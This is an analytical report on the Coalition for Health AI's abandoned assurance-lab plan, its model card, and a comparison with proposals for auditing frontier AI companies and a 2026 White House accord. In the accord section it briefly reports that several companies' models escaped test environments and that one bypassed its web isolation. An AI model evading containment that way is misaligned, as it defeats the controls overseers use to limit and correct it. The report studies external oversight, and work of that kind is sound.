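# The Coalition for Health AI as a test of third-party AI assurance

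## What CHAI proposed and what became of it

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a US nonprofit that writes guidance on the use of artificial intelligence in medicine. Its members include health systems, technology companies, professional societies and patient groups. From late 2023 its leaders also promoted a national network of independent laboratories that would test clinical AI products and publish the results. CHAI dropped that plan in 2025. Its experience is relevant beyond medicine because US states and the White House are now asking the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to hire outside auditors.

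Brian Anderson, a former family physician who is now CHAI's chief executive, helped found the group in 2021 while working at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. One of CHAI's early products was a blueprint for trustworthy health AI, which it wrote with experts from hospitals, industry and several federal agencies, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *Coalition Offers Blueprint for Trustworthy Health Care AI Implementation*. The founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million, according to an agreement that reporters obtained for Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. One startup told the same reporters that some young companies share revenue with CHAI, on undisclosed terms, instead of paying a membership fee.

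CHAI had over 1,500 member organisations in March 2024 and now reports nearly 3,000. According to its *Who we are* page, 218 of them are health systems and 75% are industry members, about a quarter of which are startups. Its membership therefore includes far more companies than hospitals, although CHAI set out to help hospitals judge what companies sell.

Hospitals did need help evaluating AI. Many clinical algorithms never go through review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medical devices, so a buyer often has only the seller's figures. A rural hospital may lack both the staff and the budget to check them. Large hospital systems each run their own checks, and a participant at a 2024 CHAI meeting complained that the quality of each evaluation "is just what they can afford to do".

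Suppose a hospital is considering buying a model that predicts which patients with chronic heart failure will soon need a bed, and the vendor reports that the model identifies nine in ten of them. The hospital has third-party assurance if an organisation that neither built the model nor will use it judges that the model meets stated criteria. That judgement may rest on an audit, a structured examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported finding. The assessor may also certify the model, which means formally stating that it meets a standard. Because the assessor might be incompetent or depend on the vendor for income, another body can accredit it, formally finding that it is competent and impartial enough to do the work. A model that passes all of these checks could still perform badly on the hospital's own patients, so hospitals also need local validation, a test on their own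 records and in their own workflow.

CHAI spoke of "certifying" laboratories, but this is closer to accreditation as defined above, because the judgement is about the tester rather than any product. A CHAI-certified laboratory could have tested a poor model and reported that it was poor.

### The laboratory plan

Anderson described the most ambitious version of the plan in a talk on 8 March 2024, reported in Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. He expected about 30 assurance labs to be running that year, all using one evaluation framework. CHAI would publish the labs' "report cards" in a public registry, with results for small and underserved groups of patients. He compared this to the Underwriters Laboratories sticker on electrical goods and the car ratings in *Consumer Reports*. CHAI also suggested that each lab would hold data from its own part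 of the country. A developer with a product for urban Black patients, for example, could then test it on records of such patients that the model had not been trained on.

CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* proposed that the labs assess a model's technical performance, bias and results for separate groups of patients, simulate what would happen if a hospital started using it, study its usability in practice, and monitor it after deployment. CHAI meant to start with labs that already tested models before deployment. It expected vendors, hospitals, insurers and organisations that build their own models to use the labs, and presented them as a complement to local validation.

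CHAI released draft rules for the labs on 18 October 2024 (CHAI, 2024). It wrote them with several would-be labs and the ANSI National Accreditation Board, a US body that accredits laboratories. The rules were based on ISO 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. CHAI added requirements for the quality and integrity of test data, drawn from FDA draft guidance on real-world data (records from ordinary care), and testing metrics from its own working groups. Labs would have to disclose conflicts of interest with model developers and protect the data and intellectual property they held. CHAI expected to finish the rules by the end of April 2025.

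*Building Trust in Health AI* describes labs "free of any commercial conflicts of interests", but under the requirement CHAI announced, labs would only have to disclose their conflicts. A lab could therefore keep a stake in a developer if it disclosed it. At the October 2024 meeting, a CHAI staff member cited manufacturing as a precedent, and an attendee noted that some laboratories in that industry both make and validate their own products, under very detailed disclosure rules.

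### The model card

The same announcement introduced the other half of the scheme, a standard model card that CHAI likened to the nutrition label on food. A work group with members from Aidoc, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Mayo Clinic, Duke and other organisations wrote the template, and CHAI put it on the code-sharing site GitHub in January 2025, as Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source* reported. The full documentation, from CHAI (2024), includes a completed card for an Aidoc product that flags CT scans showing suspected bleeding inside the skull so that radiologists can read them first.

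| Part of the card | What the developer enters | Aidoc's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Product, developer, contact for problems, release stage, date, version, countries, regulatory approval, summary | Version 2, May 2022, FDA-cleared |
| Uses and directions | Intended use and place in the workflow, users, instructions, target patients, uses to avoid | Adult head scans without contrast; only for ordering the reading queue |
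| Warnings | Known risks and limits, known biases, clinical risk level | Errors may cost radiologists time; biases "None"; risk "Low" |
| AI system facts | Outputs, model type, any foundation model underneath, data sources and types, make-up of the training data, steps against bias, maintenance and monitoring, security, means of explaining outputs | Custom neural network with a yes-or-no output; over 10,000 scans; names of data partners confidential |
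| Transparency information | Funding, third-party components, people consulted on the design | Self-funded; physicians, administrators and patient groups |
| Key metrics | For usefulness, fairness and safety in turn: goal, result, interpretation, type of test, test data, validation process | 96.15% sensitivity and 94.83% specificity on 220 cases from five US sites |
| Resources | Evaluations, trials, publications, reimbursement, whether patients should consent or be told | No clinical trial; a link to more than 100 papers and abstracts |

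A hospital can learn a lot from such a card. Sensitivity is the share of real bleeds the software flags, and specificity is the share of clear scans it does not flag. Aidoc's percentages are consistent with the software missing four of 104 bleeds and wrongly flagging six of 116 clear scans. Aidoc also reports the uncertainty, which is wide because the samples are small. The true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 90%.

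But the developer, whether a vendor or a hospital that built its own tool, fills in the card. Aidoc ran the study reported on its card. It entered "None" under known biases but also recorded that the racial make-up of the test patients was unavailable, so the study could not have detected a difference by race. The developer also picks the metrics and sets the goals (Aidoc's was 80% for both sensitivity and specificity), and the template has no pass mark. Third-party assurance needs an assessor other than the developer and criteria for the product to meet, and a model card alone provides neither. CHAI states in its documentation that the card does not replace validation by an independent evaluator such as an assurance lab, though a developer may report an evaluator's findings on it. In the original design, then, the card was a format for reporting results that somebody else would check. Aidoc's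 product did get an outside check from the FDA, but many clinical algorithms never do.

### The federal disclosure rule

For a time, federal law required much the same information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals rely on that certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. From 1 January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule required AI products distributed by health-record vendors to come with 31 "source attributes", according to *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, from DIHI, a Duke institute with a rival label. The attributes covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and known limits, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plan for maintaining it. CHAI designed its card to meet this rule, and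 the card's instructions link many of the fields to the matching paragraph of the regulation.

The duty had a narrower scope than the card. It applied to predictive tools that developers supplied as part of certified health-record software, according to *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. It did not cover products that hospitals bought separately and ran outside that software.

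ONC has now abolished the model-card provision through a rule called HTI-5, finalised on 26 October 2026. The rule removes the 31 attributes and a related duty on developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Both remain formally in force until 28 December 2026. ONC's fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, sets out its original proposal to drop 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. ONC eventually dropped only 14, but it still removed the model-card provision.

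Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the real readers of a card are a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, who read it before a tool reaches the ward. That seems the better account of what a disclosure document is for, and it means a card can be useful even if clinicians rarely open it. From the end of December, CHAI's card will be voluntary for everyone, and a hospital that wants the information will have to ask for it, ideally in the purchase contract.

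### From laboratories to partners

CHAI's leaders, including board members Nigam Shah, John Halamka and Suchi Saria, first proposed a national network of assurance labs in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. In March 2024 CHAI relaunched as a nonprofit. Two federal health officials, Micky Tripathi and Troy Tazbaz, joined its board as nonvoting members and resigned in July, the month after Republican members of Congress objected to the FDA's involvement. In August CHAI promised the first two labs by the end of the year and said about 32 member organisations were interested. The government and CHAI do not seem to have coordinated closely. When Andrea Palm, a senior health official, announced in September that the administration would launch a national network of assurance labs, Anderson told reporters that he did not know what the announcement meant.

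About 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas on 19 and 20 October 2024 to work through the details. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* reports that they could not settle who the labs' customers would be. Developers preparing for FDA review seemed a plausible market, and participants agreed that those developers should pay for the testing. Hospitals that wanted a product tested before buying it seemed another, but participants disagreed about who should pay. One doctor from a large academic centre thought the buyer should, since buyers already bear the cost of trying products out. Others pointed out that a vendor who paid might expect a stamp of approval in return, and would pass the cost on in its prices anyway. Somebody suggested splitting the bill. It was also unclear whether Duke, Mayo or Stanford, which write many algorithms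 for their own patients, would have any use for an outside lab.

People also worried about the labs' economics. One attendee compared the range of health AI products to a microwave, a boat and an airplane. A lab would struggle to support itself by testing only one kind of imaging software, given what it would have to spend to understand that software deeply, but it couldn't test products well if it accepted every kind. Hospitals and companies also feared for their intellectual property if the lab sat inside a competing institution.

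No CHAI-certified lab opened in 2024. The first certified testing service came in late May 2025, and Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* describes how it would work. Two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta, prepared a set of patient records on chronic heart failure. The software company BeeKeeperAI supplied a secure platform where a developer could run its model on those records without the schools handing over patient data or the developer handing over its code. The developer would pay a price that depended on the data, the time and the model's complexity. CHAI's review had taken a few months and covered secure infrastructure, competent staff, data quality and conflicts of interest.

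This was technically close to the original design but fell short on several other points. Anderson had promised public report cards in 2024, but CHAI now let vendors decide whether and when to publish results. The service could not do local validation. Mount Sinai, which supplied test data, had been an investor in BeeKeeperAI since the company's first large funding round. That investment ties two of the three partners together financially, though it is not a stake in the developers under test. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, said that no model was under test or in the pipeline. He explained that some startups were not ready, and that for those already selling a product, another validation "could create waves for them".

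By then CHAI had stopped using the word "lab". In early June 2025, at a members' meeting at Stanford, it presented four more companies, Signal1, LensAI (now Complira), ALIGNMT AI and Ferrum, and called all five "assurance resource providers". Unlike BeeKeeperAI, the four new companies sold software that hospitals use to keep track of the AI tools they already run. In return for CHAI's vetting, they agreed to its standards for responsible AI and built CHAI's products into their own; Signal1's system, for example, can produce a report in the form of a CHAI model card. Such software may be very useful to a hospital, but a company that provides it has not evaluated the hospital's AI tools, and neither has CHAI by approving the company.

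Accounts of when the laboratory plan ended conflict, including Anderson's own. He told Fierce Healthcare in early 2026 that it had collapsed near the start of President Trump's second term, in January 2025, after conversations in which hospitals described the trouble they had overseeing models already in use. He called the concept a misstep. But on 3 June 2025 he had told the Stanford meeting that "the assurance labs are not dead", and around the same time he attributed the change to "naming conventions". Press coverage from October 2025 reportedly still counted two certified labs. That count may have used the word "lab" loosely, since Fierce Healthcare's reporting identifies only one certified testing service, BeeKeeperAI's, and one governance company, Signal1, which signed its certification agreement that month.

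These accounts are partly compatible, since CHAI's leaders could have given up on a national network early in 2025 and gone on certifying individual companies under a new name. The claim of continuity does not fit. When asked whether he had told the 32 or so interested organisations that the labs were cancelled, Anderson replied that many of them had become the assurance resource providers, and he named Signal1 and ALIGNMT among the groups in those first conversations. But Signal1 dated its formal relationship with CHAI to February 2025, though it thought some earlier contact likely, and ALIGNMT dated its membership to that spring. CHAI probably did make the decision in early 2025, but outsiders could not have known because it announced nothing until June.

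CHAI did not drop the word "certified" until early 2026. In October 2025 two senior health officials attacked CHAI in a newspaper article, and Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition soon afterwards. In slides for a January 2026 presentation to Minnesota's health department, CHAI still offered to "certify" governance platforms. On 11 February a representative of Signal1 told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI was renaming the programme and had asked the companies in it to immediately stop describing themselves as certified. Anderson said this was because members had turned out to want a range of tools and frameworks, and that a broader "Partner Program" would replace the earlier scheme.

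### CHAI in December 2026

CHAI now mainly convenes organizations and publishes guidance. In its report on 2025, CHAI (2026) lists its priorities as bringing the industry together, building consensus standards and developing practical governance tools, and it counts more than 1,000 active working group members. It partners with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and with the national association of community health centres. In July 2026 it began an initiative to help public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026). In August it set up a group to write playbooks on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, as Hughes reported in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (2026).

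CHAI kept the public registry from its original plan but changed its contents. Developers now submit model cards through an online form, instead of the report cards from independent labs that Anderson once promised. CHAI's *Applied Model Card*, the page that explains the format, still describes the template as a draft and advertises it as a way to comply with the federal rule that ends on 28 December. Anderson still calls for evidence. On 2 December 2026 Hughes published an interview with him, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (2026), about the programmes in which states let companies try out healthcare AI. He thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is no longer policy but the lack of proof that the tools work.

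## The case for independent private assessors

Supporters of private assessors think that sellers, buyers and governments are all badly placed to produce, on their own, the proof that Anderson says is missing. CHAI's leaders made this argument for medicine in 2023. A larger group of researchers made a similar argument for frontier AI companies in January 2026, and six of those companies have since promised the White House that they will hire auditors.

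### The argument from medicine

Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* that medicine had several sets of guidance on evaluating AI but no public, nationwide way to apply them to actual models and keep assessing the consequences. The nine co-authors included Anderson, other CHAI leaders and the two federal officials who later joined its board, Tazbaz and Tripathi. The paper was therefore CHAI's own case, though it had support from within government.

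A vendor chooses the test patients, the metrics and the results it publishes, and it earns more if those results look good. Without lying, it can test at a hospital where the model happens to do well, or stop testing after a good result. Independent testing would reduce this bias and create a way to hold developers to a standard, according to the summary of the argument in Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*. The same reasoning applies to a university hospital that is proud of a tool it built.

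Buyers can't easily correct for this, even when they have the staff. Suppose 20 heart-failure patients at a small hospital needed a bed last year, and the model would have flagged 18 of them. That matches the 90% the vendor promised, but with so few patients the true figure could plausibly be as low as 70%. The hospital needs other hospitals' records to find out. Regulators have a different problem. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) describes how algorithms change over time and take in widely varying data, so a single approval may not stay accurate.

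A shared tester would spread the cost of testing across hospitals. If a hundred hospitals are considering the same model, a lab can assemble the records and check the results for each group of patients once, and all hundred can read the report. This is why Shah and colleagues called the labs a "shared resource." They also worried about fairness, because well-funded hospitals end up with better-tested tools when every hospital does its own testing. But a lab can only do the part of the work that hospitals have in common. An algorithm trained on patients in Boston may not work in Santa Fe, as Axios put it, and Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said that a model needs validation in the setting where a hospital uses it. The case for labs is therefore strongest if they are meant to make local validation smaller and cheaper.

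Independent assessors would also give buyers a common report. Mayo Clinic Platform, the Mayo division that Halamka led, counted more than 200 published suggestions for how to report an algorithm's performance, and its *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* argued for a common approach. If one vendor reports sensitivity among elderly inpatients and another reports overall accuracy among all adults, a hospital cannot tell which product is better. A standard form helps only a little, because both vendors could fill it in honestly and still have tested different patients. If a lab ran both products on the same records and used the same measures, the hospital could compare them.

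All of this supports an independent tester, but not necessarily a private one. Shah and colleagues considered local labs, government labs, commercial labs and helping developers test on site, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. Mayo Clinic Platform objected that local labs would disadvantage small hospitals and that labs run by large AI developers would be ethically doubtful. Shah and colleagues preferred a public-private partnership and proposed starting with a few labs trying different approaches. Three months later, Anderson expected about 30 labs within the year, all using one framework, which was a larger and more uniform start than they had proposed.

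The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave the idea cautious support in its *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2025). HHS mentioned CHAI's planned network and said it would consider supporting outside validation of algorithms, as Fierce Healthcare's *HHS' new AI strategic plan promises increased guidance and funding* reported. Most of what the plan proposed for healthcare delivery was technical assistance, training and explanations of how existing rules apply to AI. HHS published the plan ten days before President Biden left office, so his administration had almost no time to act on it.

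### What the NIST framework leaves open

Hospitals and vendors already had a federal guide to managing AI risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and applies to every industry. It divides risk management into four functions, and those into 72 more specific outcomes.

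The hospital considering the heart-failure model could use the four functions as follows:

- **Govern:** It writes policies for AI and decides who is responsible for the model. This function underlies the other three.
- **Map:** It sets down what the model is for, who will use it and whom an error could hurt, and decides whether to go ahead at all.
- **Measure:** It chooses metrics and tests the model, both before use and regularly afterwards.
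- **Manage:** It ranks the risks it has found and acts on them, for example by switching the model off if its performance drops.

NIST favours independent review, which it says makes testing more effective and limits internal bias and conflicts of interest, but it does not require outside assessors. Its AI RMF calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. A vendor could therefore meet this requirement with an employee from another team. NIST also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. It sets no pass marks and issues no certificate, so a vendor who follows the AI RMF may still have a poor product even if its process is sensible.

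The framework is now under revision. The Trump administration told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions would not add a pass mark or a requirement to use outside assessors.

CHAI presented its 2023 blueprint as building on NIST's AI RMF, and its list of the qualities of trustworthy health AI closely follows NIST's, with more emphasis on whether a tool is useful in care. Its later guidance covers six stages, from defining the problem to monitoring the tool in use. In *Our goal*, CHAI promised best-practice guidance "use case by use case", along with tools for continued testing and monitoring.

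A body like CHAI can add detail and a supply of vetted assessors to a general framework. NIST can only ask for suitable metrics, whereas a group of radiologists and software makers can agree which metrics suit a tool that flags bleeding on head scans. CHAI produced a good deal of this detail but very few assessors. Like NIST's framework, its model card has no pass mark, so the buyer still has to make the hardest decision, which is whether a tool performs well enough.

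### The argument for frontier companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply much of the same reasoning to the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. They want private auditors, commercial and nonprofit, to use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security and to evaluate their systems and practices against standards. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. Several coauthors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the field's growth.

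Their account of the incentives is harsher than the medical one, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about letting manufacturers certify themselves. A frontier developer competes on speed and capability while deciding whether its own system is too dangerous to release. Managers may press a safety team to narrow its checks or sign off early, and a close-knit team can dismiss its own doubts even without pressure.

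The case for private assessors over making companies publish more is also stronger for frontier AI than for medical AI. A medical vendor could usually publish its test results safely, but a frontier developer that published every detail of its safeguards might help people defeat them. Outsiders would also need expert help to interpret much of the rest. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion.

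The savings could also be larger, since thousands of businesses may build on one model and could all rely on one audit of it. An auditor who works with several developers can compare them and pass on good practice. Without audits, a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one and spend less on safety. Brundage and colleagues think audits would help customers and insurers tell the two apart. They expect some benefits even if only some companies take part. But they want wide participation, because otherwise careful companies could pay for audits while the public remained exposed to risks from unaudited ones.

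Unlike Shah and colleagues, they argue at some length that the auditors should be private. Their reasons are that most governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts and to match the industry's pace, and that no single institution should hold all the power over AI oversight. They would have governments set minimum requirements, accredit or supervise auditors, and punish negligent ones. The arguments about staff and speed are plausible. But some of their best evidence that outside testing works comes from government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. That evidence supports independent testing but has little bearing on whether the tester should be private.

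The word "audited" could mean that somebody queried a model for three weeks or spent years inside the company that developed it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | Feasible when (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with some safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Can find glaring problems; the auditor takes most company statements on trust | Now; early pilots done |
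| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; safety documents, decision records and samples of logs; interviews across departments | Can find negligence, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; assumes no active deception | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Can find most concealment; could miss extremely sophisticated deception | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
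| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several independent audit teams | Can find deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The level measures confidence in the audit's findings, so a high-level audit could still conclude that a company's safeguards are poor. At AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence in three weeks that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might report that it repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties, and the paper says the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

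Only AAL-1 was achievable when they wrote. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples, and concede that some other fields would not call work at this level an audit. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and want the most advanced developers to move up to AAL-2 soon. They estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, but call these figures very uncertain.

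### Testing a product and auditing a company

HHS's plan discusses CHAI by name. Brundage and colleagues instead draw their main lessons from food and consumer-product testing, aviation and other safety-critical engineering, financial auditing, and penetration testing, in which companies hire people to try to break into their computers. The comparison between their auditors and CHAI's labs is therefore this report's own, based on how the two are designed.

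A CHAI lab would have run a developer's product on patient records and reported how it performed. BeeKeeperAI's service was to do this without the developer handing over its code. Besides testing systems, a frontier auditor would ask who can approve a release, whether staff feel able to raise concerns, how the company protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and which models it uses only internally.

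Brundage and colleagues want this wider view because an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the company. The audited model may be the safest of many. The company may relax a filter or connect a new tool the week after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination. Or the company may protect its public service well but its model weights badly, so a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor reviewed.

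Some of these problems arise in medicine. A report on version 2 of a scan reader does not cover version 3, and an accurate alert achieves nothing if nurses have learned to ignore it. But a hospital buying a scan reader has little reason to care whether the vendor keeps a more powerful model in-house. It wants to know whether this product will work on its patients, and that requires testing the product, because a well-run company can still make a poor heart-failure model. An audit of the company is needed when a government is worried about theft, or about dangerous models that a developer never releases.

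A clinical tool built on a frontier model may need both sector-specific testing and an audit of that model. CHAI's model card has a line for any foundation model the tool uses, but the tool's maker often knows little about how that model was built. Brundage and colleagues accept that sector-specific testing has to accompany the audits they propose. They add that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if somebody has audited the frontier model it uses.

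In practice the two approaches may be more alike than they look. An AAL-1 audit typically covers one system for a few weeks, and its findings about the company concern only how the company handled that system. If developers go no further than AAL-1, frontier auditing will amount to product testing with some documents and interviews added. Auditors also need standards to audit against, and Brundage and colleagues list the company's own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Where regulations are thin, the company can largely set the standards it is audited against, much as Aidoc set its own 80% goals on the model card. Brundage and colleagues try to limit this by asking auditors to define their own metrics and criteria.

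Anderson and the frontier paper both cite Underwriters Laboratories as a precedent. Brundage and colleagues write that this model depends on people avoiding products that lack certification, which leads companies to pay for it voluntarily.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop the models from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent committee of the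 board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The passage on hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had got out of test environments. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Incidents like this are a good argument for outside checks, since the company's own control failed.

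The accord is voluntary, though its signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. Brundage and colleagues wanted private auditors under public supervision, with governments setting minimum requirements. The accord provides for private auditors but creates no new regulatory requirements. It also falls short of the wide participation Brundage and colleagues asked for, because Microsoft and Amazon, whose safety policies they reviewed alongside those of the signatories, did not sign.

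The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House published deadlines agreed with the six companies, with SpaceX replacing xAI, which it now owns (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

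The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they might audit against. CHAI instead drafted requirements for its labs first, and it needed 16 months to certify one testing service, by Fierce Healthcare's count. People who run or work for audit firms are already asking for rules about auditors (e.g., Desai, *Schellman CEO*, 2026; Federal News Network, *I audit tech companies for a living*, 2026). They would profit from a well-regulated market.

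The published deadlines do not specify how much access an auditor must get or how long the audit should take, which are the main differences between AAL-1 and AAL-2. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to look at one product for three weeks, or by commissioning a study of the whole organisation that lasts most of 2027. The company has no date by which the auditor must finish in either case.

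## Two objections: unaccountable gatekeepers and dependent assessors

Critics make two opposing objections to private assessment. The first, the main complaint of CHAI's opponents, is that private assessors will become unelected regulators whom nobody can dismiss. The second, the main worry of critics of the White House accord, is that assessors will be too weak to restrain anyone, because the company under assessment chooses the assessor, pays it and decides what it may examine.

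### The political dispute over CHAI

Startups and their investors, who had no part in planning the labs, began complaining within days of CHAI's relaunch in March 2024. They told Reader (2024), a Politico journalist, that the scheme could unfairly benefit whoever ran the labs. Halamka, who chaired CHAI's board, thought major universities would probably host them. Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, objected that several of the likely reviewers ran AI incubators, so a startup might have to submit its product to a competitor. Punit Soni, whose company Suki AI makes software to reduce doctors' paperwork, warned of regulatory capture, in which rules or rule-makers come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain.

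Republicans in Congress took up the argument. At a House hearing in May 2024, Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa asked whether the FDA would outsource certification to CHAI. She noted that Google and Microsoft were founding members and that some of CHAI's leaders worked for Mayo Clinic, which by her count had more than 200 AI deployments. She said the arrangement did not "pass the smell test". Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's medical device centre, replied that the agency might consider anything useful CHAI produced, but "they don't work for us, we don't work for them", according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*.

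On 18 June Republican lawmakers wrote to the FDA. They supported its objectives but warned it against outsourcing its responsibilities to organisations that did not guarantee small businesses a place in their governance. The two federal observers, Tripathi and Tazbaz, left CHAI's board about three weeks later, and Fierce Healthcare reported different reasons for each departure. Tripathi had just become the health department's chief AI officer and said the new job could create conflicts. The FDA, which had sent Tazbaz, said it no longer needed to be involved at that level.

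Objections continued after their departure. On 15 July the AI Healthcare Working Group (2024), an industry group, sent a letter complaining of the "cozy relationship" between senior officials and CHAI. Late in 2024 four House Republicans, including Miller-Meeks, asked Tripathi to withdraw the department's support for CHAI's model. Fox reports in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* that they objected to fee-charging labs made up of companies that compete in the same market. They also questioned whether Tripathi's office had the legal authority to create labs that would supplement FDA review.

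CHAI expected to get on better with the Trump administration. Its leaders met the transition team days after the November 2024 election, and Anderson attended the White House launch of the AI Action Plan in July 2025. He was surprised in early October when Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, denounced CHAI in a Washington Examiner article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They wrote that the Biden administration "gave CHAI and its Big Tech backers the power to regulate" health startups, and called this "regulatory outsourcing". Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. endorsed the article on 8 October and warned of a "regulatory cartel".

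Over these 19 months, the critics claimed that established organisations would set the test newcomers had to pass, that startups had little choice about joining, and that federal officials sat on the board of a likely government contractor. The evidence is better for some of these claims than for others.

### Competitors as testers

Yoo had good reason to worry about competitors. In March 2024, Halamka said that Mayo already had an assurance lab, which tested both commercial algorithms and Mayo's own. CHAI's draft rules later that year required labs to disclose such conflicts of interest but did not forbid them.

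Michael Pencina, a co-founder of CHAI, answered that large technology companies held only one of the seven votes on its board. That is a reasonable reply to a complaint about Google and Microsoft, but it doesn't address Yoo's complaint about universities and health systems. Halamka, of Mayo, chaired the board. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also had some influence beyond that one vote because they, like the other founding partners, had guaranteed seats on an advisory board that reported to the directors.

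Anderson told startups that wanted a say in the standards to join CHAI. He said that each company gets one seat in a working group and that startups outnumber the large technology companies. CHAI also promised sliding-scale membership fees, and Anderson said small rural health systems could become labs too. These rules are sensible for drafting a standard, but a startup with an equal voice in writing the test could still have had to take it at a rival's lab. BeeKeeperAI's platform later dealt with part of this problem by keeping a developer's code private.

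CHAI's critics also had interests. Yoo's firm invests in startups, and its founders have backed a $100 million effort to influence AI policy. But not all the critics wanted less testing. Shamim Nemati, a professor at the University of California San Diego, told Reader that he would prefer clinical trials at several sites under government regulation. Anderson replied that tests on past patient records would be cheaper. He was surely right, and a startup that could not afford a lab's fee would have been even less able to pay for clinical trials.

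The danger to startups remained hypothetical. According to Gizmodo, CHAI had certified two testing providers, BeeKeeperAI and Citadel AI, by October 2025, but their tests were voluntary. BeeKeeperAI's service had no models to test when it opened, and CHAI's model card had no pass mark. The critics showed that the plan would have let organisations judge their competitors, but not that CHAI had kept any product off the market.

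### Pressure to join

O'Neill told Politico that people in the industry had raised concerns that startups felt they needed to join CHAI. This is second-hand, and he named no company. CHAI says its work is voluntary. According to Anderson, about 700 of its 3,000 members are startups, and they join to understand the hospitals and life-science companies they hope to sell to.

That explanation is plausible, but O'Neill's could also be true. If a startup's customers are all in one association, and its rivals are talking to them there, it may feel it has to join even though no rule requires it. But ordinary trade associations put the same kind of pressure on companies, and "cartel" is a strong word for it. A cartel restricts what its members sell or charge, and none of the officials gave an example of CHAI doing either.

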